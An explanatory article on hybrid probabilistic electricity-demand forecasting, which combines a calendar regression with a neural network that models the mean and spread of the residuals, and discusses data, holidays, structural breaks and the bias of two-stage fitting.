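# Probabilistic forecasting with a trend-and-season regression and a neural network on the residuals

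## What the model does and what it is for

The model forecasts a time series by combining a linear regression with a small neural network. The regression describes the slow trend and the effects of the seasons, days of the week and public holidays. The network then models what the regression leaves unexplained, using the weather and its own previous outputs. Together they give a normal distribution for each future day or hour, whose mean and standard deviation can change over time. Roberto Baviera and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano developed this version of the method for electricity demand, and most of the evidence about it comes from work on electricity demand.

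Electricity companies need such forecasts well in advance because power stations, transmission lines and supply contracts take a long time to arrange. A forecast's horizon is the time between the day it is issued and the date it predicts. Short-term forecasts reach at most a few weeks ahead, mid-term forecasts from a few months to a year, and long-term forecasts further. In *Daily Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Power Consumption in North-East England*, Baviera and Messuti (2020) follow Hyndman and Fan in treating weather as the main driver of demand at the mid-term horizon. The economy and the population matter more beyond a year.

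### Why one number per day is not enough

A planner in New England might need to forecast in December how much electricity the region will use on each day of the coming year. Daily use ranged from 270 to 520 gigawatt-hours (GWh) between 2007 and 2010. A point forecast gives one value per day, such as 400 GWh for a Wednesday in July. If that value is the median, demand will exceed it about half the time, and the planner can't tell from the forecast by how much.

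A fixed safety margin doesn't fix this, because the uncertainty varies by season. Demand is most volatile in summer in New England, when air conditioning drives it, but in winter among the North-East England households that Baviera and Messuti studied. A margin wide enough for the volatile months means paying for idle capacity in the calmer ones.

Suppose two days have the same point forecast, a median of 400 GWh, but the standard deviation of log demand is 0.02 on the first and 0.06 on the second. The range that should contain demand with 95% probability is then 385 to 416 GWh for the first day and 356 to 450 GWh for the second.

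*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024) uses the term predictive distribution for the probability distribution of a future value given the data. When that distribution is normal, it is called a Gaussian predictive density, and its mean and standard deviation specify it completely. A prediction interval, which some of the electricity papers call a "confidence interval", is a range that should contain the observed value with a stated probability. For a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. Planners already work with forecasts of this type. *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem* (2019) describes a method by Hyndman and Fan that forecasts the whole distribution of annual, seasonal and weekly peak demand for regions of Australia.

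### What a demand series contains

The trend is the slow change in demand over years. Seasonality is any pattern that repeats with a fixed period. Electricity demand has yearly and weekly patterns and, in hourly data, a daily one. New England has two yearly peaks, from heating in winter and cooling in summer, and uses less on Sundays, while the North-East England households have a single yearly peak, with winter demand more than three times summer demand, and use slightly more at weekends.

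Trend, seasons and holidays make up the baseline, the part of the forecast that depends only on the date. The residual is the observed value minus the baseline. Forecasters usually take the logarithm of demand first, because demand tends to vary more when it is high. Equal differences on the log scale are equal percentage changes, so a residual of 0.05 means demand is about 5% above the baseline.

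Much of what the residuals contain is the effect of weather that is unusual for the date. The yearly curve already includes the warmth of an average 10 July, so when that day is ten degrees hotter, the effect of the extra air conditioning shows up in the residual. Residuals also persist over time, and autocorrelation measures how strongly. *Nonlinear Time Series Analysis* (2018) defines autocorrelation at a lag of $\ell$ steps as the covariance between $x_t$ and $x_{t-\ell}$ divided by the variance of $x_t$. In New England, the clearest direct link for daily residuals is with the day before, and for hourly residuals it is with the previous two hours and the hours around the same time the day before.

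### The model in one line

With $D_t$ for demand on date $t$, the model is

$$\log D_t = T_t + S_t + R_t, \qquad R_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \sigma_t^2).$$

The regression gives the trend $T_t$ and the sum of the calendar effects $S_t$. The network gives the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the residual $R_t$. Log demand is therefore normal with mean $T_t + S_t + \mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The width of the forecast comes entirely from the network, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the regression's coefficients, such as the slope of the trend.

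The model also gives a separate density for each date. The distribution of a week's total can't be calculated from these daily densities alone, because it also depends on how far an error on one day carries over to the next.

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, often an S-shaped one. Each output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values plus another constant. Training sets the weights and constants. A neuron whose value rises in hot weather and another whose value rises in cold weather add up to a U-shaped response to temperature, which roughly matches electricity demand in a region with both air conditioning and electric heating. The network in *Neural Network Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Daily Power Consumption* (Azzone and Baviera, 2021) is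 tiny by current standards, with twelve inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, for a total of 47 weights and constants.

The regression handles trend and season because it extrapolates better than the network and is easier to interpret. A forecast for next year needs trend values outside the training data. A fitted straight line continues past its last observation and a sine wave repeats, whereas a network of neurons with S-shaped activation functions flattens out once its inputs leave the training range. The regression also has one coefficient for Sundays and one for holidays, so an engineer can check whether they make sense. The network adds a nonlinear effect of temperature and lets the forecast's spread vary, which a plain linear regression can't do.

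Scarce data is another reason for the split. Three years of daily records give only about 1,100 observations, and a longer history may not help. Baviera and Messuti note that mergers and rapid market changes alter a supplier's customer base, so a long homogeneous series is hard to find. With so few observations, it seems wasteful to make a network learn the weekly pattern from scratch. In *RNN(p) for Power Consumption Forecasting*, Baviera and Manzoni (2026) compared networks with and without first removing the seasonal pattern, and found that removing it improved the forecasts on both of their datasets.

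The split between the regression and the network is not strict. Eight of the twelve inputs to Azzone and Baviera's network are calendar variables, partly because the spread of demand depends on the time of year. The split also means that if demand departs from its old trend during the forecast year, the baseline's error grows and the network cannot correct it, because the network receives the weather, the date and its own earlier outputs but no new observations of demand.

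### Known and unknown weather

The network needs a temperature for every day of the forecast, but next July's temperatures are unknown in December. There are two ways to supply the missing temperatures, and they produce very different scores.

In a known-weather, or *ex-post*, forecast, the researcher gives the model the actual weather from the test year but not the demand. Hyndman and Fan introduced the technique to this field in 2010. It is a good test of the model because it separates the relation between weather and demand from errors in weather forecasting. Nobody could have issued such a forecast at the time. Its nearest practical use is to estimate what demand would be if a summer had particular weather.

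An unknown-weather, or *ex-ante*, forecast uses only information available on the day of issue, as a planner must, so future weather has to be simulated or predicted. Most published scores for these hybrids, including all the main results for the two models at the centre of this literature, are for known-weather forecasts. When Azzone and Baviera replaced the true temperatures of 2012 with simulated ones, their average percentage error rose from 1.74% to 6.01%.

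### Where the method came from

An earlier hybrid, presented in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model* (Zhang, 2003), treated a series as the sum of a linear and a nonlinear component. An ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors, formed the linear part, and a neural network modelled the rest. Zhang's hybrid gave point forecasts. Unlike the regression described above, its linear part captured persistence, which the newer models capture mostly through the network.

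Many variants followed, but splitting a series in two did not always improve the forecast. Ilic, Görgülü and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable boosted linear regression for time series forecasting*, describe a comparison by Taskaya-Temizel and Casey in which the components beat their hybrids on five of nine datasets. Lee and Cho (2021), in *National-scale electricity peak load forecasting*, found that hybrids clearly improved on a linear model of South Korea's peak demand. But an LSTM, a larger type of network with an internal memory, did about as well alone as in a hybrid.

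The other idea is a network that outputs the parameters of a distribution. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) added a second output for the variance and trained the network to maximise the likelihood of the data under a normal distribution. On artificial data with normal noise, 94.6% of new observations fell within two predicted standard deviations, close to the 95.4% expected in theory. On laser measurements, where the errors were not normal, the share was 88.0%. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) allows a mixture of several distributions, and Bishop and Qazaz later described Nix and Weigend's network as the special case with a single Gaussian. In finance, *Experiments in predicting the German stock index DAX* (Ormoneit and Neuneier, 1996) used density-estimating networks to forecast the index's return and volatility.

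Electricity forecasters were slow to adopt this. Azzone and Baviera cite only one earlier application to electricity consumption, a 2018 study in which Vossen and colleagues forecast household demand one hour ahead. According to *Probabilistic Short-Term Low-Voltage Load Forecasting using Bernstein-Polynomial Normalizing Flows* (2021), Vossen's group used a mixture of Gaussians, which suits one household's erratic demand better than a single Gaussian.

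The Milan group started with GPX, Baviera and Messuti's 2020 model, which combines a calendar regression (with one autoregressive term) and a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. The Gaussian process treats the residuals as jointly normal, with a stronger correlation between days of similar weather. Azzone and Baviera then replaced it with a neural network that takes its own previous mean and standard deviation as inputs. They called the result NAX, after ARX, the standard linear autoregression with outside inputs such as temperature. Baviera and Manzoni's RNN(p), as revised in June 2026, extends this feedback to several chosen lags and moves from daily to hourly forecasts. Its preferred form feeds back the outputs from 1, 2 and 24 hours earlier.

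### The data behind the results

Most of the evidence comes from two public datasets. The New England series covers six US states. ISO New England, the regional grid operator, publishes the figures, and a 2017 forecasting competition with 177 teams made them a common benchmark. Azzone and Baviera summed the hourly figures into daily totals, while Baviera and Manzoni kept them hourly. The London series is net load, which is consumption minus renewable generation.

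| | New England load | London net load |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2007–2016 (daily study), 2007–2014 (hourly study) | 2014–2019 (hourly) |
| Training, validation, test | 2007–2010, 2011, 2012 | 2014–2017, 2018, 2019 |
| Hourly mean in training years | 14,714 MWh | 3,310 MWh |
| Hourly range in training years | 8,894 to 26,705 MWh | 1,828 to 5,348 MWh |
| Weather variables | two temperatures | temperature, precipitation, cloud at three levels, solar irradiance, wind at two heights |

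The New England papers contain two inconsistencies that could confuse anyone trying to reproduce the work. Azzone and Baviera call the second temperature "wet bulb" and Baviera and Manzoni call it "dew-point", but both report a mean of 37.80 °F for 2007–2010, so it is almost certainly the same series. The daily study gives mean demand as 335 GWh, while 24 times the hourly mean is 353 GWh, which suggests that the printed figure has two digits swapped.

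Net load is a different kind of target because weather affects both how much electricity people use and how much solar panels and wind turbines produce. As the number of solar panels grows, midday net load falls even if consumption does not. Baviera and Manzoni's regression can capture some of this decline because it fits a separate trend for each hour of the day.

The evidence outside these two series is more scattered. Baviera and Messuti used three years of daily data from one large household supplier. *A Hybrid Model for Forecasting Short-Term Electricity Demand* (2022) presents HYENA, which uses a linear model for the effects of calendar, holidays and installed capacity and an LSTM for the weather-driven remainder. *Predictive Accuracy of a Hybrid Generalized Long Memory Model* (2022) combines a long-memory linear model with a wavelet-based neural network to forecast electricity prices.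 Ilic and colleagues describe a retail version by Gur Ali and Pinar, in which a regression accounts for calendar, season and promotions, and a second stage extrapolates the residual sales.

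## Fitting the regression for trend, season and calendar

The regression needs one clean series with one value per date. Azzone and Baviera average the temperatures over each day to match New England's daily load totals. In *Mid-Term Probabilistic Load Forecasting with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a Milan master's thesis that reworks NAX in detail, Manzoni (2020) argues that pooling the region's eight zones limits the noise from local events. But pooling also leaves a single average temperature for a region whose coast and interior often have different weather.

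Azzone and Baviera then delete 29 February, so that every year has 365 days and the yearly curve stays aligned with the calendar. The model therefore has no forecast for that date, even though their test year, 2012, was a leap year. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, Zimmermann and Ziel (2024) forecast hourly load a year ahead in 24 European countries. They keep 29 February and give it the same position in the year as 28 February. Hourly data also have a missing hour in March and a repeated hour in October, when the clocks change. Zimmermann and Ziel interpolate the missing hour and average the two values for the repeated one.

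A single outlier can distort a yearly curve fitted to only two or three years of data. Baviera and Messuti found one in their household data, on 25 July 2015. They removed it, fitted the regression and put it back, so it affected no coefficient but still appeared among the residuals. The same procedure found no outliers in the New England data for 2007–2010. Zimmermann and Ziel's method uses a running median of three hours, so it catches an isolated bad reading but not several in a row.

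### Why logarithms

As Manzoni puts it, yearly, weekly and holiday effects multiply in the original series and add up in its logarithm. Suppose people use 9% less electricity on Sundays. The drop is 27 GWh in a week when weekday demand is 300 GWh, and about 40 GWh when it is 450 GWh. A regression on raw demand has a single Sunday coefficient in GWh, so it must be wrong in at least one season. A regression on log demand can use the same coefficient, −0.094, in both weeks.

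Taking logs also evens out the spread, but only the part that is proportional to the level of demand. In the New England data, logs shrink the summer peaks somewhat, but Manzoni concedes that the plots before and after the transformation look much the same. The network's standard deviation has to account for the remaining variation in spread.

Taking logs is optional, and some good forecasters don't do it. Zimmermann and Ziel, for example, model load directly in gigawatts. Using logs also means converting the forecasts back, and the exponential of a mean log forecast is the median of demand, not its mean.

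### The formula

With $D_t$ for demand on day $t$, counted from 0 on the first date, the daily regression is

$$\log D_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 \sin(\omega t) + \beta_3 \cos(\omega t) + \beta_4 \sin(2\omega t) + \beta_5 \cos(2\omega t) + \beta_6\,\mathrm{Sat}_t + \beta_7\,\mathrm{Sun}_t + \beta_8\,\mathrm{Hol}_t + R_t$$

where $\omega = 2\pi/365$. The last three regressors are dummy variables, which equal 1 on a Saturday, Sunday or holiday and 0 otherwise. The first two terms are the trend $T_t$, and the rest, apart from the residual $R_t$, make up $S_t$. The NAX paper's printed formula uses $\beta_3$ twice and never uses $\beta_5$, and its table of estimates lists Sunday before Saturday, the reverse of the formula. Manzoni's thesis prints the indices without the overlap.

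Ordinary least squares finds the nine coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Unlike training a network, this is a direct calculation with a single answer. Because the regression has no weather variables, its coefficients may absorb some of the weather's effect.

A sine and a cosine of the same period, each with its own coefficient, add up to a single wave whose height and timing are free:

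$$a\sin(\omega t) + b\cos(\omega t) = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}\,\cos(\omega t - \varphi)$$

A wave with a period of one year has one peak, which is enough for the North-East England households but not for New England, which has peaks in summer and winter. The second pair has a period of half a year, so it adds two equal peaks six months apart. Adding the yearly wave raises one and lowers the other, so the summer peak can be higher than the winter one. Four coefficients therefore describe the yearly curve. The curve is smooth, so it can't follow a sudden change such as the start of the Christmas holidays.

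### Reading the New England coefficients

Azzone and Baviera report estimates for 2009–2011. The printed intercept is 0.385, but the log of a typical day's demand in GWh is about 5.9, so they appear to have rescaled log demand to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying a coefficient by the original range of log demand and taking the exponential converts it to a ratio of demand levels. Daily demand ranged from 270 to 520 GWh in 2007–2010, which gives a log range of about 0.655. For the Sunday coefficient, $-0.146 \times 0.655 = -0.096$, and $e^{-0.096} = 0.91$, so demand is 9% lower than on an ordinary weekday.

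| Term | Printed estimate (standard error) | Approximate effect on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −0.146 (0.008) | 9% lower |
| Saturday | −0.120 (0.008) | 8% lower |
| Holiday | −0.060 (0.016) | 4% lower |
| Half-yearly sine and cosine | 0.136 and −0.043 (0.004 each) | wave of 9–10% either side |
| Yearly sine and cosine | −0.003 and −0.028 (0.004 each) | wave of 2% either side |
| Trend | −0.16 (0.04) | falling, at an unclear rate |

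The half-yearly wave is about five times as large as the yearly one, as expected where heating and air conditioning both matter. With the printed coefficients, it peaks in late February and late August, several weeks after the region's usual extremes of cold and heat. This lag may mean that a sign or the starting date differs from the printed formula, so for reproducing the work, refitting the regression is safer than copying the table.

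The paper doesn't give the unit of time for the trend, so only the trend's sign can be interpreted safely. The unit can't be a day, because demand would then fall by 10% every day.

### A separate regression for each hour

The daily pattern in hourly demand changes with the season and the day of the week, so Baviera and Manzoni split the series into 24, one for each hour of the day, and fit the same nine-coefficient regression to each separately. The 4 a.m. regression can then have a flatter yearly curve and a smaller weekend drop than the 4 p.m. one.

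The alternative is one large regression with waves for the day, week and year, and products of those waves. Manzoni compared the two on New England data for 2009–2012. The 24 small regressions left a sum of squared residuals of 116.84, against 179.88 for the single large one, although they used fewer coefficients (216 against 247). These figures measure fit to the training data, not forecast accuracy, but a 35% reduction with fewer coefficients is hard to attribute to overfitting.

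Using a separate regression for each hour is an old idea. According to Manzoni, a team that included Engle and Granger used it to win one of the first electricity forecasting competitions. Its drawback is that nothing links the 4 a.m. regression to the 5 a.m. one. If an evening is unusually warm, the regression for each hour makes its own error, and these errors form a run in the residuals. RNN(p) therefore puts the 24 sets of residuals back in time order and gives the network the whole hourly series.

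### Holidays

With a single holiday dummy, the regression applies the same percentage reduction in demand to every holiday and adds it to the weekend reduction. Neither assumption is quite right. By the New England estimates, a holiday that falls on a Sunday would reduce demand by about 13%. But when Labour Day fell on a Sunday in Germany in 2016, Zimmermann and Ziel saw almost no reduction beyond the normal Sunday one.

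Zimmermann and Ziel separate holidays tied to a weekday, such as Good Friday, from those tied to a date, such as 1 May. Holidays tied to a weekday move around the calendar but have a stable effect. The effect of a fixed-date holiday depends on the day of the week, so they multiply it by a factor that is 0 on Sundays and close to 1 from Tuesday to Thursday. Each holiday has its own curve, which runs from midday on the day before to midday on the day after, and the period from 18 December to 6 January has a separate curve.

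Leaving out all these holiday terms raised their average error in Germany from 2.32 to 2.69 GW. In France it made almost no difference (3.76 against 3.80 GW). Baviera and Messuti likewise report that their results for North-East England households were robust to including UK holidays. The value of the extra detail therefore depends on who uses the electricity. Holiday effects are also hard to estimate from a short series, because three years of data contain only three Christmases.

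### How many years to use, and where the trend leads

To choose the length of the training window, Azzone and Baviera trained models on one, two, three and four years of data and compared their errors on 2011. The error fell up to three years and rose at four, so they chose three. A changing market could explain this, as they suggest, but the choice rests on a single validation year. They also changed the window for the regression and the network together, so the test doesn't show which of them the fourth year made worse. Baviera and Manzoni trained their final New England models on five years, and Zimmermann and Ziel used four.

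A short window is risky mainly because of the trend. Suppose demand runs 5% above normal in the last three months of the window and then returns to normal. Least squares fits part of this rise as trend and extends it into the forecast. In a regression with a trend and the two pairs of waves, the baseline for the following year is too high by an average of 5.7% with a one-year window, 2.6% with two years, 1.7% with three and 1.3% with four. The three-year figure is about as large as NAX's average error for 2012 with known weather. Without a trend term, the three-year baseline would be only 0.4% too high, but it would miss any real growth.

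The standard errors understate the uncertainty in the trend because the usual formula assumes independent residuals, and daily residuals are far from independent. In the North-East England data, the coefficient on the previous day's log demand is 0.82. If New England's residuals persisted that strongly, the true standard error of the slope would be about three times the reported one, and the downward trend would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

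The trend term can have a large effect on the forecast. In Baviera and Messuti's model, it lowers demand by about 8% a year. The daily slope is only −0.0000436, but the equation also includes yesterday's demand, which carries each day's decline forward, so the long-run slope is $-0.0000436/(1-0.819)$ a day. They estimated this trend from two years of data and extended it through a third. A supplier that is losing customers could well shrink at that rate, but it could also stop shrinking at any time.

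### When the pattern breaks

The Covid lockdowns of 2020 are the best-documented break. In France, the errors of the usual short-term electricity load models rose from around 1% to around 5% in the first weeks (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020, *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*). Demand fell, and the daily pattern on working days came to resemble a Saturday's.

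The recovery from the 2020 lockdown caused more error in year-ahead forecasts than the fall in demand did. Zimmermann and Ziel model the trend as a level that moves each week by about a third of the latest forecast error, rather than as a straight line. The forecast holds the last level constant for the whole year, so forecasts issued in spring 2020 carried the lockdown's low demand forward for twelve months, while actual demand recovered soon after the restrictions ended.

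To fix this, they added a dummy variable for lockdown weeks. Its estimated effect was a drop of 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, and the underlying level returned to its earlier range. Across 100 sampled forecasts, most of them issued at other times, the average error fell from 3.76 to 3.60 GW in France and from 2.32 to 2.29 GW in Germany. In France, a version with no moving level had an even lower error, 3.53 GW. The fix also relied on hindsight, since nobody in April 2020 knew the dates of the later lockdowns.

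The same dummy could go into a hybrid's regression, where it would keep the lockdown weeks from tilting the trend. The forecaster would still have to set it to 0 or 1 for the coming year, and past data can't show which value will be right.

Obst and colleagues instead kept the shape of each fitted effect and rescaled the effects as demand data came in, using a Kalman filter, which revises estimates with every new observation. They allowed one large jump in the scales at the start of the lockdown. They also adjusted the French model with data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. These methods brought accuracy close to its pre-pandemic level. But they need new demand data every day, so they can't correct a forecast already issued for the whole year.

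*Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) treats the shift in French demand during the energy crisis of winter 2022–2023 as another break of this kind, and also uses a model that updates as data arrive. The published tests of NAX and RNN(p) cover neither the pandemic nor the energy crisis, because the New England data end in 2016 and the London data in 2019.

### Checking what is left

On its own, the regression missed New England's daily demand in 2012 by an average of 6.00%. Three checks on the residuals show that these errors contain structure that a second stage could model.

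Autocorrelation is high from one day to the next, as one would expect if hot spells last several days.

The second, partial autocorrelation, measures the link with an earlier day after removing the effect of the days in between. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.7, and days two apart are linked only through the day between them, the correlation at lag 2 will be 0.49 but the partial autocorrelation will be zero. In New England's daily residuals, Manzoni finds that the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is statistically significant but far weaker than at lag 1, which supports feeding back only the previous day's output in NAX. The lags in RNN(p) come from the same check on the hourly residuals.

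The last check is for a unit root. Each shock to a series with a unit root shifts it permanently, so the series does not tend back to a fixed level. If the residuals had a unit root, demand could drift ever further from the baseline, and a year-ahead forecast built on that baseline would be of little use. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test regresses each change in the series on the previous value and on recent changes, and it rejects a unit root if high values tend to be followed by falls. It rejected one for the daily residuals, and Baviera and Manzoni report p-values below $10^{-15}$ for both of their hourly series.

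Zimmermann and Ziel did not run unit-root tests because they distrust them on electricity data, which has breaks, nonlinearities and overlapping seasons. They think load does contain a unit root, since the level in their model kept moving when they fitted it, although dropping that level lowered the error in most of their countries. Both positions may be partly right, because most of the variation in hourly residuals fades within days, and a test dominated by that variation can reject a unit root even if there is also a slow drift. The tiny p-values are good evidence that the residuals return towards the baseline after a heat wave, but much weaker evidence that the baseline will still be accurate a year later.

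## Fitting the two parts separately or together

Azzone and Baviera keep the regression's coefficients fixed while they train NAX's network, and Baviera and Manzoni do the same for RNN(p). This two-stage procedure is simple, but because temperature is seasonal, the yearly curve picks up most of its effect on demand before the network is trained. A second stage that receives only raw temperature will then underestimate how strongly demand responds to the weather.

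### How the second stage loses the slope

A linear example shows the size of the problem. Suppose log demand $y_t$ depends on the season and on temperature $x_t$:

$$y_t = s_t + b\,x_t + e_t, \qquad x_t = m_t + a_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the normal temperature for the date, $a_t$ is the anomaly (the departure from normal), and $e_t$ is noise. Both $s_t$ and $m_t$ are combinations of the regression's sine and cosine terms.

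The first stage regresses demand on those terms alone. Its fitted curve is $s_t + b\,m_t$, which includes the effect of normal temperature, so the residual is $r_t = b\,a_t + e_t$. Regressing this residual on raw temperature gives, apart from sampling error,

$$\hat b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_t, x_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_t)} = b\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_t)} = b\,(1 - R^2)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance of temperature that the season explains. If that share is 80%, the second stage recovers only a fifth of the true slope.

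Fitting the two parts separately can move a forecast in the wrong direction, as well as making the slope too small. New England's daily temperature had a mean of about 50 °F and a standard deviation of 17.7 °F in 2007–2010. If a single yearly wave explained 80% of the variance, the normal temperature would run from about 27 °F in midwinter to 72 °F in midsummer, which is realistic for the region. Suppose that demand falls by 1% for each degree of warming, as it might where electric heating dominates. A mild January day at 38 °F, when 28 °F is normal, should then have demand about 10% below the baseline. The second stage instead multiplies a slope of −0.002 by −12, the difference between 38 °F and the yearly mean, and forecasts demand 2.4% above the baseline.

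### The theorem that repairs it

For linear regressions, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem provides an exact remedy. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that a predictor's coefficient in a regression with several predictors equals the coefficient from regressing the outcome on that predictor's residual, the part that the other predictors don't explain. Replacing the outcome with its own residual is optional. The two-stage method removes the season from demand but skips the necessary step of removing it from temperature.

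The theorem grew out of a disagreement among economists about whether to remove the trend from each series before a regression or include a trend term in it. In 1933 Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved that the two methods give the same coefficient, and Michael Lovell later extended the result to seasonal adjustment. The result is pure linear algebra, as *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) emphasizes, so it also holds when the residuals are autocorrelated or far from normal.

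One way to apply it is to add the season terms to the second stage. In the example, the coefficient on temperature is then the full slope $b$, and the season terms contribute $-b\,m_t$, which cancels the effect of normal temperature already in the baseline. For the mild January day, the temperature term contributes +12% and the season terms −22%, which leaves the correct −10%.

Researchers in other fields have made this mistake often enough that papers have been written about it. In *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, Freckleton (2002) criticized ecologists for regressing residuals when they should have used one multiple regression. In the accounting paper *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, Chen, Hribar and Melessa showed that the usual two-step procedure biases the coefficients and their standard errors, which can produce false findings and hide real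 ones. The size of the bias depends on the correlations between the regressors, as in the formula above. They found significant bias in many of the four common research settings they examined.

One remedy is to include the explanatory variables from both stages in the second regression, according to Liu Guanchun's (刘贯春) summary of that paper. Liu also warns that when a study explains the size of the residuals, such as their absolute value, a single joint fit is the best choice. This warning is relevant to a hybrid that forecasts a spread, but a network with two outputs should be less affected because it estimates the spread around its own corrected mean rather than the baseline.

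These critics are concerned with bias in the coefficients, which matters to a forecaster only if it makes the forecast less accurate. A biased coefficient can be harmless if another term compensates for it. When raw temperature is the only input to the second stage, no other term compensates, and the forecast is wrong on days with unusual weather, which the second stage is meant to handle.

### What this means for the network's inputs

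The regression has eight regressors besides its intercept, and the eight calendar inputs to NAX's network are probably the same ones. Azzone and Baviera repeat them to capture nonlinear effects of the season. The theorem suggests a second benefit, which they don't mention. Each hidden neuron starts from a weighted sum of all its inputs, so if those include the sine and cosine terms, it can subtract the normal temperature from the actual one and respond to the anomaly.

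The theorem guarantees this correction only for linear regressions. When demand has a U-shaped response to temperature, the first stage absorbs the average seasonal effect of the whole curve, and the network has to remove it. A network with three hidden neurons and a penalty on large weights may remove only part of this effect, and doing so leaves less capacity for other patterns.

Another remedy is to give the second stage temperature anomalies instead of raw temperatures. In the linear case this recovers the full slope if the normal temperatures come from the same season terms and the same dates as the regression. With other normals, such as 30-year averages, the anomaly still contains a little seasonal variation and the slope is slightly too small. The network would still need the date in a place like New England, where ten degrees above normal raises demand in July and lowers it in January.

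A forecaster can also remove the bias by changing the first stage. In *Short-term Renewable Energy Forecasting in Greece using Prophet Decomposition and Tree-based Ensembles*, Vartholomaios, Karlos and colleagues (2021) used Prophet, a Facebook tool that models a series as the sum of trend, seasonal and holiday effects. They included weather variables in Prophet's fit but subtracted only its seasonal component before training a second model. In the linear example this removes the bias, though they don't present it for that purpose. When temperature is in the first regression, the season terms no longer pick up part of its effect. Subtracting the season alone leaves $b\,x_t + e_t$, and regressing that on raw temperature gives $b$.

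### Does removing the season first help?

The bias might be a reason to skip the first stage and train the network on the original series. Baviera and Manzoni tested this on New England's hourly load for 2012, using known weather. They measured the mean absolute percentage error and the average pinball loss (APL), which is the mean error of the forecast percentiles from 1 to 99.

| Lags fed back (hours) | APL, season removed first | APL, raw series | Percentage error, season removed first | Percentage error, raw series |
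|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122.1 MWh | 138.5 MWh | 2.26% | 3.12% |
| 1 and 2 | 119.1 MWh | 132.1 MWh | 2.20% | 2.97% |
| 1, 2 and 24 | 111.6 MWh | 126.3 MWh | 2.08% | 2.83% |

When the season was not removed first, the full model's pinball loss rose by 13% and its percentage error by 36%. The gap of about 15 MWh is several times the standard errors across training runs (1.0 and 2.4 MWh), so lucky starting weights are unlikely to explain it. Removing the season also mattered more than the choice of lags. The simplest network on the residuals, which feeds back only the previous hour, did better than the full network on the raw series.

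The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors, rose by only 11%. The gap between the two measures could arise if the extra errors fell mostly in hours of low demand, when the same error in megawatt-hours is a larger percentage of demand. The appendix has no breakdown by hour to confirm this.

The test supports having a first stage, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The first stage removes both trend and season, while the network's calendar inputs don't include a trend. The network on the raw series therefore appears to have had no trend input, which may explain some of its extra error. The hybrid was also a larger model. By Baviera and Manzoni's formula, a network with ten hidden neurons and three lags has roughly 260 weights here, and the 24 hourly regressions add 216 coefficients. A larger network might have reduced part of the difference in error, and there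 is no mention in the appendix of a new search for the best settings on the raw series.

The test also does not compare separate fitting with joint fitting, because both versions in the table train the network by itself. A joint fit would keep the regression but estimate its coefficients together with the network's weights. Neither of the two main papers includes such a fit.

### Fitting both parts at once

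A joint fit chooses all the coefficients and weights together to minimize one measure of error. Its main difficulty is identifiability, because the data may not single out one value for each coefficient. Suppose demand is 9% lower on Sundays and both the regression and the network have a Sunday input. The forecasts are the same whether the regression contributes the full −9% or contributes −4% and the network −5%. These forecasts may be good, but an engineer can no longer read the Sunday effect from the regression.

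*Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) solves this by orthogonalization. The network's last hidden layer produces learned features for each observation. The method regresses each feature on the variables in the linear part, keeps only the residuals, and uses a weighted sum of them as the network's output. The network then cannot contribute any effect that the linear part could express, so the whole linear Sunday effect must appear in the Sunday coefficient. The software package *deepregression* (2021) implements this approach and lets each parameter of the forecast distribution have its own sum of linear terms, smooth curves and network outputs. A Gaussian model could therefore have one Sunday coefficient for the mean and another for the spread.

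Orthogonalization has a close connection with the two-stage method. Let $X$ hold the calendar terms, $\tilde U$ the orthogonalized features and $\gamma$ their weights, and let $Py$ be the ordinary least-squares fit of $y$ on $X$. If the spread is constant, the joint fit minimizes a sum of squares that splits in two:

$$\lVert y - X\beta - \tilde U\gamma \rVert^2 = \lVert Py - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lVert (y - Py) - \tilde U\gamma \rVert^2$$

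The ordinary regression coefficients minimize the first term, and the second term is the error of a network trained on the regression's residuals. The joint fit therefore gives the same $\beta$ as fitting the regression first. The gain over a careless two-stage fit comes from removing the season from the network's features, which is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell remedy again.

The two methods differ when the spread varies, as it does in New England. A Gaussian likelihood weights each squared error by $1/\sigma_t^2$, so a day with a standard deviation of 0.02 counts nine times as much as a day with 0.06. Ordinary least squares weights all days equally. A joint fit could therefore estimate the calendar effects more precisely by relying more on the less variable months. But least squares has a single exact solution, while joint training by gradient descent may stop before it reaches a good value for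 the trend. With three years of data, it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

NeuralProphet, a neural-network extension of Prophet, separates its parts differently. In its basic additive form, it jointly trains separate modules for trend, seasons, holidays, past values and outside variables, and adds their outputs. The seasonal module receives only the date, and a weather module would receive only the weather, so no other module can learn the Sunday effect in the seasonal module's place. However, a simple sum of modules can't represent a temperature effect that depends on the date. Temperature and season also remain correlated, so a short series may not separate their effects precisely.

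Actuaries have a version that starts from a fitted regression. A skip connection carries the regression's prediction past the hidden layers to the output, where the network's own contribution is added. The network's output weights are set to zero at the start, so the first forecast is identical to the regression's, and training then moves away from it only where this improves the fit. If the regression coefficients stay frozen and the two parts are added on the log scale, this is another form of the two-stage method. If the coefficients are free to change, only the starting point and early stopping keep them close to their original meaning.

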